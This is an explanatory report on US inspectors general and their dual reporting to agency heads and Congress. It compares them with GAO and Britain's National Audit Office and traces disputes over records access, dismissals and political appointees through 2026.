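# Inspectors general and dual reporting as a model for independent internal oversight

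## What inspectors general are and to whom they report

An inspector general (IG) heads an independent audit and investigation office, called the office of inspector general (OIG), inside a US federal agency. The office's auditors examine how the agency spends money and runs its programs, and its investigators look into fraud and misconduct by employees, contractors and grant recipients. Most inspectors general work under the Inspector General Act of 1978 (the IG Act). The Act's central feature is dual reporting, which means that an inspector general reports to both the head of the agency and Congress.

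The arrangement addresses an old problem in auditing. If an auditor's boss also runs the programs under review, an honest report can embarrass the person who controls the auditor's assignments, budget and career. The Senate committee that considered the 1978 bill called this an "inherent conflict of interest" and wrote that the inspector general model removes it, in a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service primer *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). "Removes" is too strong, since an inspector general still works inside the agency and under its head. Congress limited the head's control and added a second recipient for the findings.

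### The failures at Health, Education, and Welfare

Problems at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) persuaded Congress to act. HEW expected to spend $118 billion in fiscal year 1976, more than a third of the federal budget, and in 1975 a House subcommittee held hearings on how it guarded that money. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Department of Health, Education, and Welfare* (1976) presents the subcommittee's findings. HEW officials could not estimate their losses to fraud, and they gave congressional committees at least four different totals for the number of programs they ran, from 250 to 320. The department had more than 129,000 employees, but its central investigative unit, the Office of Investigations and Security, had only ten investigators. The Department of Agriculture, whose programs cost less than a tenth as much, had more than 200. By June 1975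 the HEW unit had about a ten-year backlog of uninvestigated cases.

Understaffing, which a new reporting line would not have fixed, caused much of that backlog. But the committee also found structural faults. Most of HEW's fraud units reported to the officials who managed the programs the units investigated. The department's Audit Agency was much larger, with 884 authorized positions, but it reported to the assistant secretary who served as comptroller. That official also ran budget planning, payroll and data processing, all of which the Audit Agency had to review. The Office of Investigations and Security needed approval from the Secretary or Under Secretary to open a case, but its charter did not guarantee it access to either.

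From these facts, the House Committee on Government Operations argued that employees "may be inhibited" from writing a thorough report that would embarrass their superiors, and that a superior who received such a report had little reason to pass it upward. This was a claim about risk, and the committee's firmest numbers were about staffing. The committee also found that HEW had never told Congress fully and accurately how serious its fraud problems were. That finding bears more directly on the design Congress later chose, because better auditors who answered only to the Secretary would not necessarily have made HEW more open with Congress.

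The committee's immediate recommendation was nonetheless modest. It asked the Secretary to place the main audit and investigative units under a single official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programs. There were precedents. Congress had created an "inspector general and comptroller" at the State Department in 1959, and Secretary of Agriculture Orville Freeman had set up an inspector general in 1962. Freeman later told government auditors that combining auditors and investigators in one unit had given his department an ability to find problems that it could not have gained otherwise.

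Congress created an inspector general for HEW by law in October 1976. The provision was part of a bill that also conveyed federal property interests in Utah, and White House advisers recommended that President Ford sign it (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11347*, 1976). The new Department of Energy got an inspector general in 1977. In 1978 the IG Act extended the model to 12 more departments and agencies, including Agriculture, Labor, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and the Veterans Administration. In *Memorandum on the Inspector General Act of 1978*, President Jimmy Carter (1978) told the heads of all 12 that the new officials would take over "virtually all of your audit and investigative resources" and asked each head to suggest at least three candidates for the post.

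### The two reporting lines

Congress gave the offices three purposes:

- to audit and investigate the agency's programs and operations;
- to recommend policies that make those programs more economical, efficient and effective, and that prevent and detect waste, fraud and abuse;
- to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of fraud and other serious problems, and of progress in correcting them.

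Inspectors general report to both the agency head and Congress. The head controls the agency's programs and can act on the findings, while Congress writes the laws that govern the agency and approves its funding. The inspector general prepares a semiannual report for both, and uses a "seven-day letter" to report particularly serious or flagrant problems in between. Both documents go first to the agency head, who may comment on the semiannual report but must forward the original text of both to Congress unaltered. Inspectors general also send findings and recommendations directly to Congress.

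The Act places the inspector general under the agency head's "general supervision", which gives the head less authority than the phrase suggests. The head may discuss priorities, dispute a finding, reject a recommendation and comment on the office's budget request, but may not prevent the inspector general from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, except in some cases on national security grounds. At HEW, by contrast, an investigation needed the Secretary's approval before it could begin.

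The agency head also may not give the inspector general a program to run, because Congress prohibited any transfer of "program operating responsibilities" to these offices. The Congressional Research Service (2005) ties this rule to the offices' lack of power to correct problems themselves. An inspector general who both managed and audited a benefit program would recreate the old conflict of interest inside the new office.

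### Seventy offices of several kinds

As of July 2026 the Congressional Research Service counted 70 statutory inspectors general. The IG Act governs 63 of them, and separate statutes govern the other seven.

| Kind of office | Number | Who appoints the inspector general | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | 33 | The President, with Senate consent | Cabinet departments and larger agencies, such as Defense, Justice and NASA |
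| Designated federal entity (DFE) | 30 | The head or governing board of the body | Smaller bodies, such as Amtrak, the Peace Corps and the National Science Foundation |
| Under other statutes | 7 | The President, with Senate consent, for two; the head of the body for five | The Central Intelligence Agency and the intelligence community as a whole; five legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress |

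In 35 of the 70 offices, the head or board of the audited body chooses the inspector general, so the conflict that worried the Senate committee partly remains. Congress accepted this for smaller bodies and added other protections.

Most inspectors general may examine only their own agency and the outsiders it funds, such as contractors and grantees. The inspector general of Homeland Security, for example, reviews information security throughout that department but not at other agencies. Inspectors general and agencies do not always match one to one. The Defense Department has five inspectors general under these laws, not counting those of the armed services, while the one at the Federal Reserve also covers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The office at the US Agency for International Development still oversees foreign aid funds that the State Department now manages. Congress has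 at times created temporary "special" inspectors general for problems that cross agency lines, though none is operating now. The one for Afghanistan reconstruction could trace reconstruction money through every agency that spent it.

Congress has made four substantial amendments to the IG Act:

- In 1988 it created the DFE category, gave each establishment office its own appropriations account and required outside reviews of every office's work.
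- In 2008 it set up the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), a coordinating and oversight body, and required advance notice to Congress before the removal of an inspector general.
- In 2016 it strengthened access to agency records and let the offices compare data across agencies' computer systems more freely.
- In 2022 it demanded fuller reasons for a removal and narrowed the choice of who may serve as an acting inspector general.

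### Powers and kinds of review

An inspector general has direct access to the agency's records, without asking the managers under review to select them. The Act also allows the office to subpoena documents, take testimony under oath and ask other federal, state and local bodies for help. The office hires its own staff. It takes complaints of waste, fraud and abuse from agency employees and must protect their identities. Since 2002, criminal investigators in offices headed by a presidential appointee have also had police powers, including authority to carry firearms, make arrests and execute search warrants.

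Inspectors general have not always been able to exercise their legal powers in practice. In 2014, 47 of them complained to Congress that agencies were refusing or restricting access to records. They asked for a strong reaffirmation of the original Act's intent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Inspectors General* (2016) recounts, and Congress eventually responded with the 2016 amendment. The second reporting line, to Congress, gave them somewhere to take the dispute, since nobody inside an agency ranks above its head.

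Inspectors general do three main kinds of work. A performance audit usually covers a whole program across many offices and must meet the auditing standards of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. An inspection or evaluation tends to be narrower, often covering a single facility or one aspect of a program, and follows CIGIE standards that require less documentation. An investigation concerns the conduct of particular people and can lead to prosecution, repayment or dismissal.

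The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used all three to examine how long veterans wait for medical appointments. The investigation came first. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2016), an anonymous tipster alleged through the office's hotline that managers at the VA hospital in Salisbury, North Carolina, were "gaming" their figures to appear to meet a goal of seeing patients within 14 days of the date they wanted. Investigators found that more than half of the schedulers were routinely "fixing" dates to fit the 14-day window, according to the Salisbury Post's *Federal investigation*. An employee at a women's clinic told investigators that some patients had waited more than 500 days for someone to schedule an appointment.

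The VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Veteran Wait Time Data, Choice Access, and Consult Management*, published in March 2017, covered the whole regional hospital network for North Carolina and Virginia. It found that the network's wait-time figures were too unreliable to support any decision. Waits were much longer than the scheduling system showed, because managers had not made sure that staff followed the scheduling rules. The auditors estimated that 36% of appointments for new patients involved a wait of more than 30 days, with an average of 59 days in that group. The trade publication Fierce Healthcare reported these figures in *OIG*. The errors also made a significant number of veterans ineligible for Choice, a program that let those facing long waits see private doctors.

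The VA Office of Inspector General's *Healthcare Inspection* covered only the VA's Alaska system. According to its summary, Senator Lisa Murkowski had asked the office to check what had become of recommendations from a 2015 report on scheduling, staffing and quality of care there. The office reports to Congress, and in this case a senator followed up on an earlier report by requesting another inspection.

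### Recommendations without the power to order

None of these reviews required the VA to change anything. An inspector general can demand documents and publish conclusions, but has no general authority to take corrective action. That authority belongs to the people who run the agency. The audit of the regional network made ten recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health and the network's director. The Under Secretary agreed with four and agreed "in principle" with the other six, and the VA Office of Inspector General tracked all ten until it closed the last in August 2018. The Salisbury investigation contained no recommendations, and the office sent it to another part of the department, according to the Salisbury Post's *Salisbury VA director touts recent improvements, raises possibility of employment changes*. The VA was left to decide what happened to the staff involved.

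There is good reason for the separation, since an auditor who gave orders would later have to judge the results. But it makes the value of a finding depend heavily on who receives it and what that person is willing to do. In one discouraging example, the regional audit noted that many of the problems with access to VA care that reviewers had reported over the previous decade were still present in 2016.

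The agency head is best placed to fix a problem quickly but often has the most to lose from its disclosure. Congress has less to lose and can hold hearings, change the law or attach conditions to the agency's funding, but its members have to notice the report and care enough to use it. An inspector general who reported only to the agency head would resemble HEW's internal auditors, with better access to records and more investigators. Reporting to Congress as well gives the agency head a reason to respond that doesn't depend on goodwill.

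## Placing the auditor inside the agency or under the legislature

Where to place an audit office is the first decision in designing one, because its place in government largely determines who can appoint, fund and dismiss its head, and how easily its staff can learn what happens in the agencies they audit. An inspector general works inside the agency, while a legislature's own audit office sends staff in from outside. Congress has set up both kinds of office. It created what is now GAO in 1921 and passed the IG Act in 1978.

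### How GAO works

The Comptroller General leads GAO for a single 15-year term. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the President nominates the Comptroller General and the Senate confirms the nominee. When the post is vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties must recommend at least three candidates, but the President need not pick one of them. The President cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, who can be removed only by Congress, through impeachment or a joint resolution based on permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony, or seriously immoral conduct.

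Either chamber of Congress can order a GAO review, a committee can request one, and the Comptroller General can start one without being asked. In practice, Congress sets the agenda. Orice Williams Brown, acting Comptroller General since December 2025, told Senate appropriators that congressional requests and legal mandates consistently take up 95% or more of GAO's resources (Brown 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*).

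GAO has a legal right to agency records, but enforcing it takes time. GovInfo's *Availability of information and inspection of records* sets out the procedure:

1. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General may write to the agency head, who has 20 days to respond and explain any refusal.
2. The Comptroller General may then report the refusal to the President, the Attorney General, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the agency head and Congress.
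3. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington.

GAO can subpoena contractors and other outsiders, but not a federal agency. It can sue an agency for records, except foreign intelligence records and records that another statute protects. The President or the OMB director can block a suit over certain internal or law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations.

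The right to sue is also less secure than it looks. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of an energy policy task force. Its lawyers argued in *Walker v Cheney reply* that the Comptroller General was enforcing a statutory right to information. The judge dismissed the case for lack of standing because the Comptroller General had not shown the concrete injury that federal courts require. GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress amended the statute to endorse such suits expressly. But standing is a constitutional requirement, so the amendment strengthens GAO's case but does not guarantee that a court will hear it.

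### Why Congress's auditor may not carry out the law

GAO's attachment to Congress also limits the powers it can hold. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a lower ceiling on the deficit each year. If the forecast deficit exceeded the ceiling, the Comptroller General had to determine the necessary spending cuts, and the President had to order exactly those cuts. Several members of Congress and a federal employees' union challenged the law.

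In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this procedure by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger based his opinion on Congress's power to remove the Comptroller General. Under the Constitution, Congress may remove an officer who executes the law only by impeachment, but it had kept the power to remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution as well. Officials have reason to obey whoever can dismiss them. Deciding on the cuts was executive work, because it meant interpreting the law and binding the President to the result. Congress would therefore have been executing its own law through an officer it controlled.

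Justice Byron White dissented. He thought the danger was remote because a joint resolution needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and Congress had never removed a Comptroller General. The majority answered that grounds such as "inefficiency" were broad enough to cover a disagreement over policy.

The ruling does not restrict GAO's audits, because Congress may gather facts to help it legislate. It does prevent Congress from giving GAO the power to order an agency to change its spending and, by the same reasoning, the power to make arrests. Inspectors general belong to the executive branch, so their offices can employ criminal investigators.

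### The British version

The UK's National Audit Office also works for the legislature, but British law gives the opposition and backbench members of Parliament more say over its leadership and funding. Under the National Audit Act 1983 and a 2011 act, its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons who serves a single ten-year term. The Crown appoints the Comptroller after a Commons vote. The Prime Minister can move the motion only with the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, who by convention comes from the opposition. Dismissal requires a vote of both Houses.

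The budget has a similar safeguard. The office sends its spending plan to the Public Accounts Commission, which has nine members of Parliament, only one of them a minister (the Leader of the House of Commons). The commission takes advice from the Treasury, may change the plan, and then puts it to the Commons for approval. The Comptroller and Auditor General decides what to examine, but may not question the merits of the government's policy objectives.

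These rules suit a system in which the governing party normally controls the Commons, because without them a vote of the legislature would often amount to a decision by the government. The British office also audits every department's accounts each year, which gives its staff some of the familiarity that an inspector general gets from working inside the agency.

### What each position gives the auditor

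| | Inspector general inside the agency | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Direct, but the IG Act provides no right to sue an agency that refuses | By request, with a right to sue about 40 days after a formal demand |
| Inside knowledge | Staff follow one agency for years | Staff can compare agencies and trace a problem across them |
| Speed | Can begin with an employee's tip | Usually begins with a request or mandate from Congress |
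| Investigative powers | Subpoenas and sworn testimony; some offices can make arrests and execute search warrants | Subpoenas only to people outside the federal government; no police powers |
| Independence from the auditee | Partial: the agency head supervises, and the President or the head can dismiss | Strong: neither the President nor an agency head can dismiss |
| Exposure to legislative politics | Moderate: Congress provides the money and receives the findings | High: Congress also sets most of the agenda and can remove the head |

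GAO has a stronger legal remedy than an inspector general because it can sue for records, but it has less everyday access to them. A lawsuit can take years, while an inspector general's auditors may work down the hall from the people who keep the files. GAO is clearly more independent of the executive branch. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative, tried to place a team at GAO in 2025. GAO's leaders refused and reminded employees that the office was not subject to DOGE or to executive orders.

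### When agencies refuse an outside auditor

An office outside the executive branch still needs that branch's cooperation. In May 2025 the White House told GAO that it would cooperate only where doing so did not impede the President's agenda, according to Government Executive (2025). A year later GAO's leaders told staff that they had met "significant access issues" and named OMB and the Small Business Administration among the least cooperative agencies, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. OMB's director is one of two people who can block a GAO lawsuit by certification.

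For its report *DOGE* (2026), GAO asked 25 agencies about DOGE personnel who also held posts in the Executive Office of the President. Ten agencies had not provided the information by late July 2026, about 16 months after the audit began. The Executive Office answered some questions but supplied no documents and did not respond to interview requests. GAO therefore could not establish how many of the 206 people it identified had completed ethics training or disclosed their finances. NOTUS reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau refused to cooperate with a separate review for much of 2025, so analysts had to rely on court filings and press releases.

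Some agencies have argued that GAO lacked authority because the review was requested by a committee's ranking member, its senior minority-party member. This objection looks weak as a reason to withhold records because, although the statute refers to requests from a committee, it also allows the Comptroller General to begin a review without any request. The objection may still work as a tactic if the committee's majority does not want to press the agency.

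Despite these cases, GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". GAO does not count how many reviews run into obstruction, so no one can compare the rate with earlier years. The problem has occurred under both parties. Under President Biden, the Education Department repeatedly delayed giving GAO information about the federal student aid form, and GAO finished its work after members of Congress intervened at its request.

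### Pressure on an auditor inside the agency

Inspectors general face refusals too, and 47 of them complained to Congress about this in 2014. Their particular weakness is that the officials they embarrass may have power over their careers. In February 2025 the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) warned that a freeze on foreign aid had put more than $489 million of food at risk of spoiling or being diverted. President Trump dismissed him the next day. The timing does not prove that the warning was the reason, but it gave other inspectors general cause to worry that similar warnings could end their own jobs.

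The office outlasted its head and most of its agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress continued to fund it for 2026 and restated its jurisdiction. A statutory office can therefore survive the loss of its leader, although auditors who have just seen their leader dismissed may choose safer subjects to audit.

### GAO's leadership and budget in 2025 and 2026

Congress's auditor, GAO, is more exposed to Congress. Comptroller General Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and in November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, to succeed him. OMB and GAO were already in open conflict over impoundment, the withholding of money that Congress has appropriated. Krawzak (2026) recounts in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* that GAO had found in September 2026 that the administration had illegally canceled $810 million in spending,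 and that OMB's director had called GAO "hyper partisan".

The commission that should have recommended candidates never met, according to Gary Peters, the Homeland Security committee's senior Democrat. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, reports that in two of the three previous searches the parties could not agree and sent the President separate lists. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, pointed to this history and said that Democrats were free to submit their own names. But in those earlier searches the members had interviewed candidates and deliberated, and David Walker, whom President Clinton chose, was on both parties' lists.

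Ueland told senators that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". The committee advanced his nomination by 8 votes to 7 on December 1, 2026. *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (Bracken, 2026) quotes a letter from 540 former GAO employees, who warned that if one party sees the leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* that the full Senate had yet to vote and that one Republican, Thom Tillis, was insisting on a separate vote for Ueland. The choice matters more because the 15-year term protects a partisan appointee as firmly as an impartial one.

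One proposed remedy is to let Congress appoint the Comptroller General. A coalition of groups from across the political spectrum urged this in an appeal covered by Newhouse (2026) in *Congress — not the president — should appoint the next GAO head*. The change would keep the White House from choosing its own auditor, but it would also make GAO's power to sue agencies harder to defend, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that officials appointed by Congress may not bring lawsuits to enforce the law.

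GAO's budget has also been in dispute. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut it by nearly half, which Democrats called retribution for GAO's impoundment findings, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). The Senate resisted, and Congress kept GAO at $811.9 million for 2026. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to cut GAO's budget to $611.9 million and to bar the agency from suing under the 1974 law that restricts impoundment, according to Roll Call. *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability*, a letter from the Project On Government Oversight, notes that GAO had sued under that law only once, against the Ford administration, and estimates that the cut would eliminate 1,000 jobs.

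Legis1 reported that the Senate advanced a stopgap bill in August 2026 to hold funding at its 2026 level until December 11. Because costs keep rising, even level funding has shrunk GAO, from the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in 2025 to 3,353 in 2026, by Brown's figures.

The change of leadership also matters for GAO's own inspector general. Under the statute on GovInfo, the Comptroller General appoints this official and can remove them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. This is the embedded design, with the same conflict of interest. The inspector general's office, which has about 17 staff, warned in its *Semiannual Report to Congress, September 1, 2025 through March 31, 2026* (2026) that support from the next Comptroller General "is not assured" and asked for a guaranteed minimum budget.

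### Special inspectors general

Temporary special inspectors general fall between the embedded office and the legislative one. They have the tools of an ordinary inspector general but can work across agencies. Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008. SIGAR could audit the whole government's effort to train Afghan forces, while the Defense Department's inspector general could examine only the military's part. It reported to the Secretaries of State and Defense as well as to Congress. Congress set up similar offices for the 2008 bank rescue and for pandemic recovery.

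The original law required SIGAR to close after unspent reconstruction money fell below $250 million, and the office closed in January 2026. An end date keeps an emergency measure from becoming a permanent bureaucracy, and it suits a program that is itself temporary. But Congress must set up a new office each time, often after spending has begun, and then loses a team that has spent years learning the subject.

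### Choosing a design

An audit office inside the agency is better when problems are hard to see from outside, as with falsified records, employee fraud, or a technical system that takes years to understand. The agency must be large enough to keep a permanent audit staff busy, and the office's head must not depend entirely on the people under review to keep the job. An office under the legislature is better for comparing agencies, tracing problems that span several of them, and judging an agency's top leadership or the President's own staff. It loses most of its value if the legislature will not defend its access to records.

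Having both an internal and a legislative auditor takes money and time. OMB (2025) complained that it had fewer than 500 employees and about 50 GAO reviews open at once. OMB was in open dispute with GAO, but the burden is real, and a small body may need only one permanent auditor and an occasional outside review. The case for both is stronger in a large department, because the offices do different work and one can check the other. GAO writes the audit standards that inspectors general follow and has examined how CIGIE's Integrity Committee handles complaints against inspectors general.

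A second office also helps when the first comes under attack. The President can dismiss the inspectors general of Cabinet departments and larger agencies but not the Comptroller General, and the House's proposed cuts to GAO would not have reduced the budgets of those inspectors general. This protection is weakest when one party holds both the White House and Congress. The President can then dismiss inspectors general with little risk of a hearing, and the majority in Congress can cut GAO's budget and confirm the President's choice to lead it.

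## Serving the agency head and Congress at the same time

An inspector general acts on behalf of, and answers to, two principals: the agency head and Congress. Principals rarely know as much about a job as the agent who does it for them, so they rely on rewards, penalties and whatever results they can see. Economists call an arrangement in which one agent has several principals "common agency". Each principal has its own rewards and penalties, and an agent who cannot please them all will tend to favor the one that can help or harm the agent most.

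Suppose an inspector general learns in March that a benefits system keeps paying people who have died, and that the agency could fix it by August. The agency head wants a private warning and time to make the repair. Congress votes on the agency's budget in June and wants to know before then. Both want the payments to stop, and their requests are reasonable, but the inspector general has to decide when to publish and how bluntly to write.

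Congress is also less of a single principal than the agency head. The majority and the minority often want different facts from an inspector general, and the committee that writes an agency's laws and the committee that funds it may want different work.

### What cooperation and criticism buy

The agency head can help an inspector general get information and results. An inspector general has a legal right to records but often needs someone to explain which ones matter, and only the agency can put a recommendation into effect. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Oversight of Inspector General Act* (1998) hearing, the inspector general of Health and Human Services, HEW's successor, described consulting the Secretary's priorities when planning the office's work and said that an inspector general "has to earn a seat at the table". In return, the office's recommendations appeared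 in proposed laws and new regulations.

An inspector general who criticizes the agency publicly earns trust in Congress, whose members have little reason to defend an office that only reassures them, but loses goodwill inside the agency. Laguarda (2021), in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight*, opens with an agency head, a former governor of Pennsylvania, complaining that the state's inspector general had not been "constantly criticizing and embarrassing us". Laguarda thinks an inspector general's core mission is to assist Congress. But the IG Act requires inspectors general to report to both the agency head and Congress, and their work is of little use to Congress if nobody adopts their recommendations.

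The agency head has more power over an inspector general than Congress does. The head is there every day, and either the head or the President can dismiss the inspector general. Congress can neither dismiss nor reinstate one, and the tools it does have take months and usually need a majority. An inspector general who responds only to these incentives will therefore favor the executive side unless Congress is paying attention.

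Two studies based on interviews with inspectors general examined how they handle reporting to both the agency head and Congress. Paul Light argued in *Monitoring Government* (1993) that they had concentrated on whether people followed the rules, because such compliance work produces many countable findings for which presidents and members of Congress can both take credit. In his view, they paid less attention to whether an agency had the staff and program design to succeed. *Walking the Line* (2016), by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies federal management, examined the balance between independence and impact. The Congressional Research Service cites it for the point that an inspector general needs enough distance to judge the agency objectively and a good enough working relationship with it for the judgment to have any effect. Interviews are good evidence of how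 officials experience the pressure of serving both, but weaker evidence of whether it changed what their offices published.

### The Justice Department's objection

Before the IG Act passed, Justice Department lawyers called an early version of the bill unconstitutional in *Inspector General Legislation* (1977), a memorandum for the Attorney General. They objected mainly that it gave inspectors general "divided and possibly inconsistent obligations" to two branches of government. An inspector general would work under the agency head's supervision but report directly to Congress without clearance and supply any document Congress requested. The President would lose the chance to claim executive privilege, the right to withhold some internal information from Congress.

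They wanted all reports to reach Congress through the agency head, who would have power over the contents. They also wanted to drop the rule that the President must explain to Congress the removal of an inspector general. They thought continuous supervision of agencies was not a proper job for a legislature, but acknowledged that Congress had already passed many laws with similar reporting duties.

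Congress partly accommodated the objection by sending the reports through the agency head but not letting the head edit them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee recognized that the arrangement could cause tension but concluded that the "potential advantages far outweigh the potential risks". This was a prediction, since only two departments had inspectors general of this kind at the time, and the older of the two had been created less than two years before. But the failures at HEW had given Congress good evidence about the alternative.

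In a 1989 opinion, the Justice Department set another limit. It advised that inspectors general must normally refuse to give Congress confidential information about open criminal investigations, since a leak could warn a suspect. But this means that the executive branch itself defined the limits of an exception to the duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed."

### The FBI's records

The sharpest dispute over divided obligations began in 2010, when lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, objected to giving certain files to the department's inspector general. The IG Act gave inspectors general access to "all records" available to their agencies, but the lawyers pointed to other laws that restrict who may see grand jury testimony, wiretap contents and some consumer credit information. None of those laws listed inspectors general as permitted readers. FBI lawyers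 started to review files before releasing them, which slowed the inspector general's work.

The Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General settled disagreements over access to records case by case, and gave permission when they judged that a review would help them do their own jobs. Michael Horowitz, who became inspector general in 2012, got records this way, but he objected that an overseer should not need permission from the department under review. The arrangement also made access depend on the interests of only one of the inspector general's two principals, because a review could help Congress without helping the Attorney General.

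Congress first tried to settle the matter through the department's 2015 funding law, which barred the department from spending money to deny its inspector general timely access. Then on July 20, 2015, after a 14-month wait, the department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that largely supported the FBI. The office reasoned that the general words "all records" did not clearly override specific privacy laws. It would forbid disclosure in some cases but allow it in many others, for example where a review was closely connected to criminal law enforcement or would help senior officials supervise that enforcement.

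Von Spakovsky and Seibler (2015), in *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, objected that the opinion gave officials discretion to withhold information from the person responsible for investigating them. The opinion's categories were narrower than that, but in practice someone in the department had to decide whether each request fitted one of them, so the criticism was largely fair.

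The department had a serious argument. Grand jury and wiretap secrecy protects people whom prosecutors may never charge, and courts often expect Congress to say so clearly before a general law overrides a specific protection. But the IG Act already allowed the Attorney General to block a review to protect certain sensitive information, if Congress was notified. The FBI's approach could produce a similar result without notifying Congress.

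Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which gives inspectors general access to their agency's records unless a statute expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access. Agencies can still stall, however. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* reports that in 2025 the Department of Homeland Security delayed or denied its inspector general's requests more than 20 times in six months, sometimes citing "management preference". The Education Department's acting inspector general, René Rocque, complained to the Secretary about "unreasonable denials and delays" and lost the post shortly afterward. Her office's final report included a section on what the department had withheld, so Congress at least learned of the refusal.

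### Inspectors general and the anti-fraud task force

Agencies can also weaken an overseer's independence by offering a closer partnership. On March 16, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14395, which created a task force against fraud in federal benefit programs, such as food stamps and Medicaid. The Vice President chairs it, and 11 departments and agencies must send representatives. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing the Task Force To Eliminate Fraud* (2026), allows the Vice President to add inspectors general, who are not automatic members.

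The order puts the task force under the President's "direct supervision and control", a much tighter chain of command than the "general supervision" in the IG Act. It also requires each member to submit a plan for carrying out the new anti-fraud measures within 90 days. Read literally, this requirement would cover any inspector general who joined, even though the IG Act forbids giving inspectors general programs to run. However, the order says officials must apply it consistently with existing law.

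The case for involving inspectors general early is strong because an agency often cannot recover money once a criminal has it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14395, "Establishing the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud"* (2026) cites a GAO estimate that agencies lose between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. It also notes that weak checks before payment, such as letting applicants certify their own eligibility, contributed directly to billions of dollars in losses during the pandemic. Inspectors general have investigated such fraud for years, and the IG Act makes them responsible for preventing fraud as well as detecting it. The idea is not specific to one party, since the Biden administration also brought inspectors general into meetings with agencies and OMB about anti-fraud controls.

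Inspectors general who help design an agency's procedures may later have to criticize them in an audit, as the Congressional Research Service points out. GAO's auditing standards call this a self-review threat. If an inspector general helped choose an identity check for food stamps, and the check cut off thousands of eligible people, an honest audit would have to include the office's own advice among the causes.

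Laguarda had made a broader version of this argument in a 2021 article, before the task force existed. The article describes inspectors general at ten agencies doing enforcement work alongside their agencies' own, such as investigating violations of transportation safety rules. Laguarda accepts that this work is useful but would leave it to the agencies or the Justice Department.

An inspector general can reduce the conflict by giving advice in writing, publishing it, leaving the decision to the agency and letting GAO or another inspector general audit the outcome. Acting jointly with the agency head is much harder to defend. According to *Trump Is Turning Government Watchdogs Into MAGA Lapdogs*, an opinion piece in The Daily Beast, the Labor Department's inspector general, Anthony D'Esposito, and the acting Secretary of Labor issued a joint directive in 2026 demanding that financial institutions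 freeze nearly $1 billion in unspent funds tied to pandemic unemployment fraud. The freeze may have been justified, but if it included legitimate money, D'Esposito would be responsible for investigating a mistake in an order he had signed.

The anti-fraud campaign may also draw attention away from the agencies. Broadwater (2026), in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission*, reported that some new inspectors general had directed investigations at alleged fraud in the states instead of at the agencies they oversee. States spend a great deal of federal money, so examining them is proper work for an inspector general, but the office may have to drop other work to do it.

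### Political appointees inside the offices

After dismissing many inspectors general in January 2025, President Trump gave several of the posts to people with political careers. D'Esposito is a former Republican congressman. Cheryl Mason, the inspector general of Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to Doug Collins, the Secretary she now oversees. Some offices also have political appointees in management jobs below the inspector general, which the Congressional Research Service calls "a marked deviation from past precedent".

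In an earlier and cruder case, the White House made Howard Elliott acting inspector general of the Transportation Department in May 2020 while he continued to run the department's pipeline safety agency, as Government Executive's *Watchdog Groups Highlight Potential Issues of Acting IGs Holding Dual Roles* (2020) reported. If Elliott's staff audited pipeline safety, they would be auditing their own boss. Congress ruled out that arrangement in 2022 by restricting acting posts to certain officials in the inspector general community, but the restriction does not cover lower-level managers.

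The most detailed account of what followed concerns Veterans Affairs. An introductory line in the NOTUS article mentions "canceled reports". The cases it goes on to describe are slightly different:

- Mason ended the office's public alerts about urgent problems after the Secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff. She confirmed the change and said the alerts were burdensome and had little effect.
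- She delayed reports on the department's troubled electronic health records and limited discussion of staff shortages. She said her office was waiting for clearer workforce goals from the department.
- She removed whole sections about the loss of primary care doctors from at least one report, according to drafts that NOTUS obtained. She told employees that the subject was outside the report's scope.
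- She stopped offering congressional committees briefings before publication. They now receive one on the day of release, and only if they ask.

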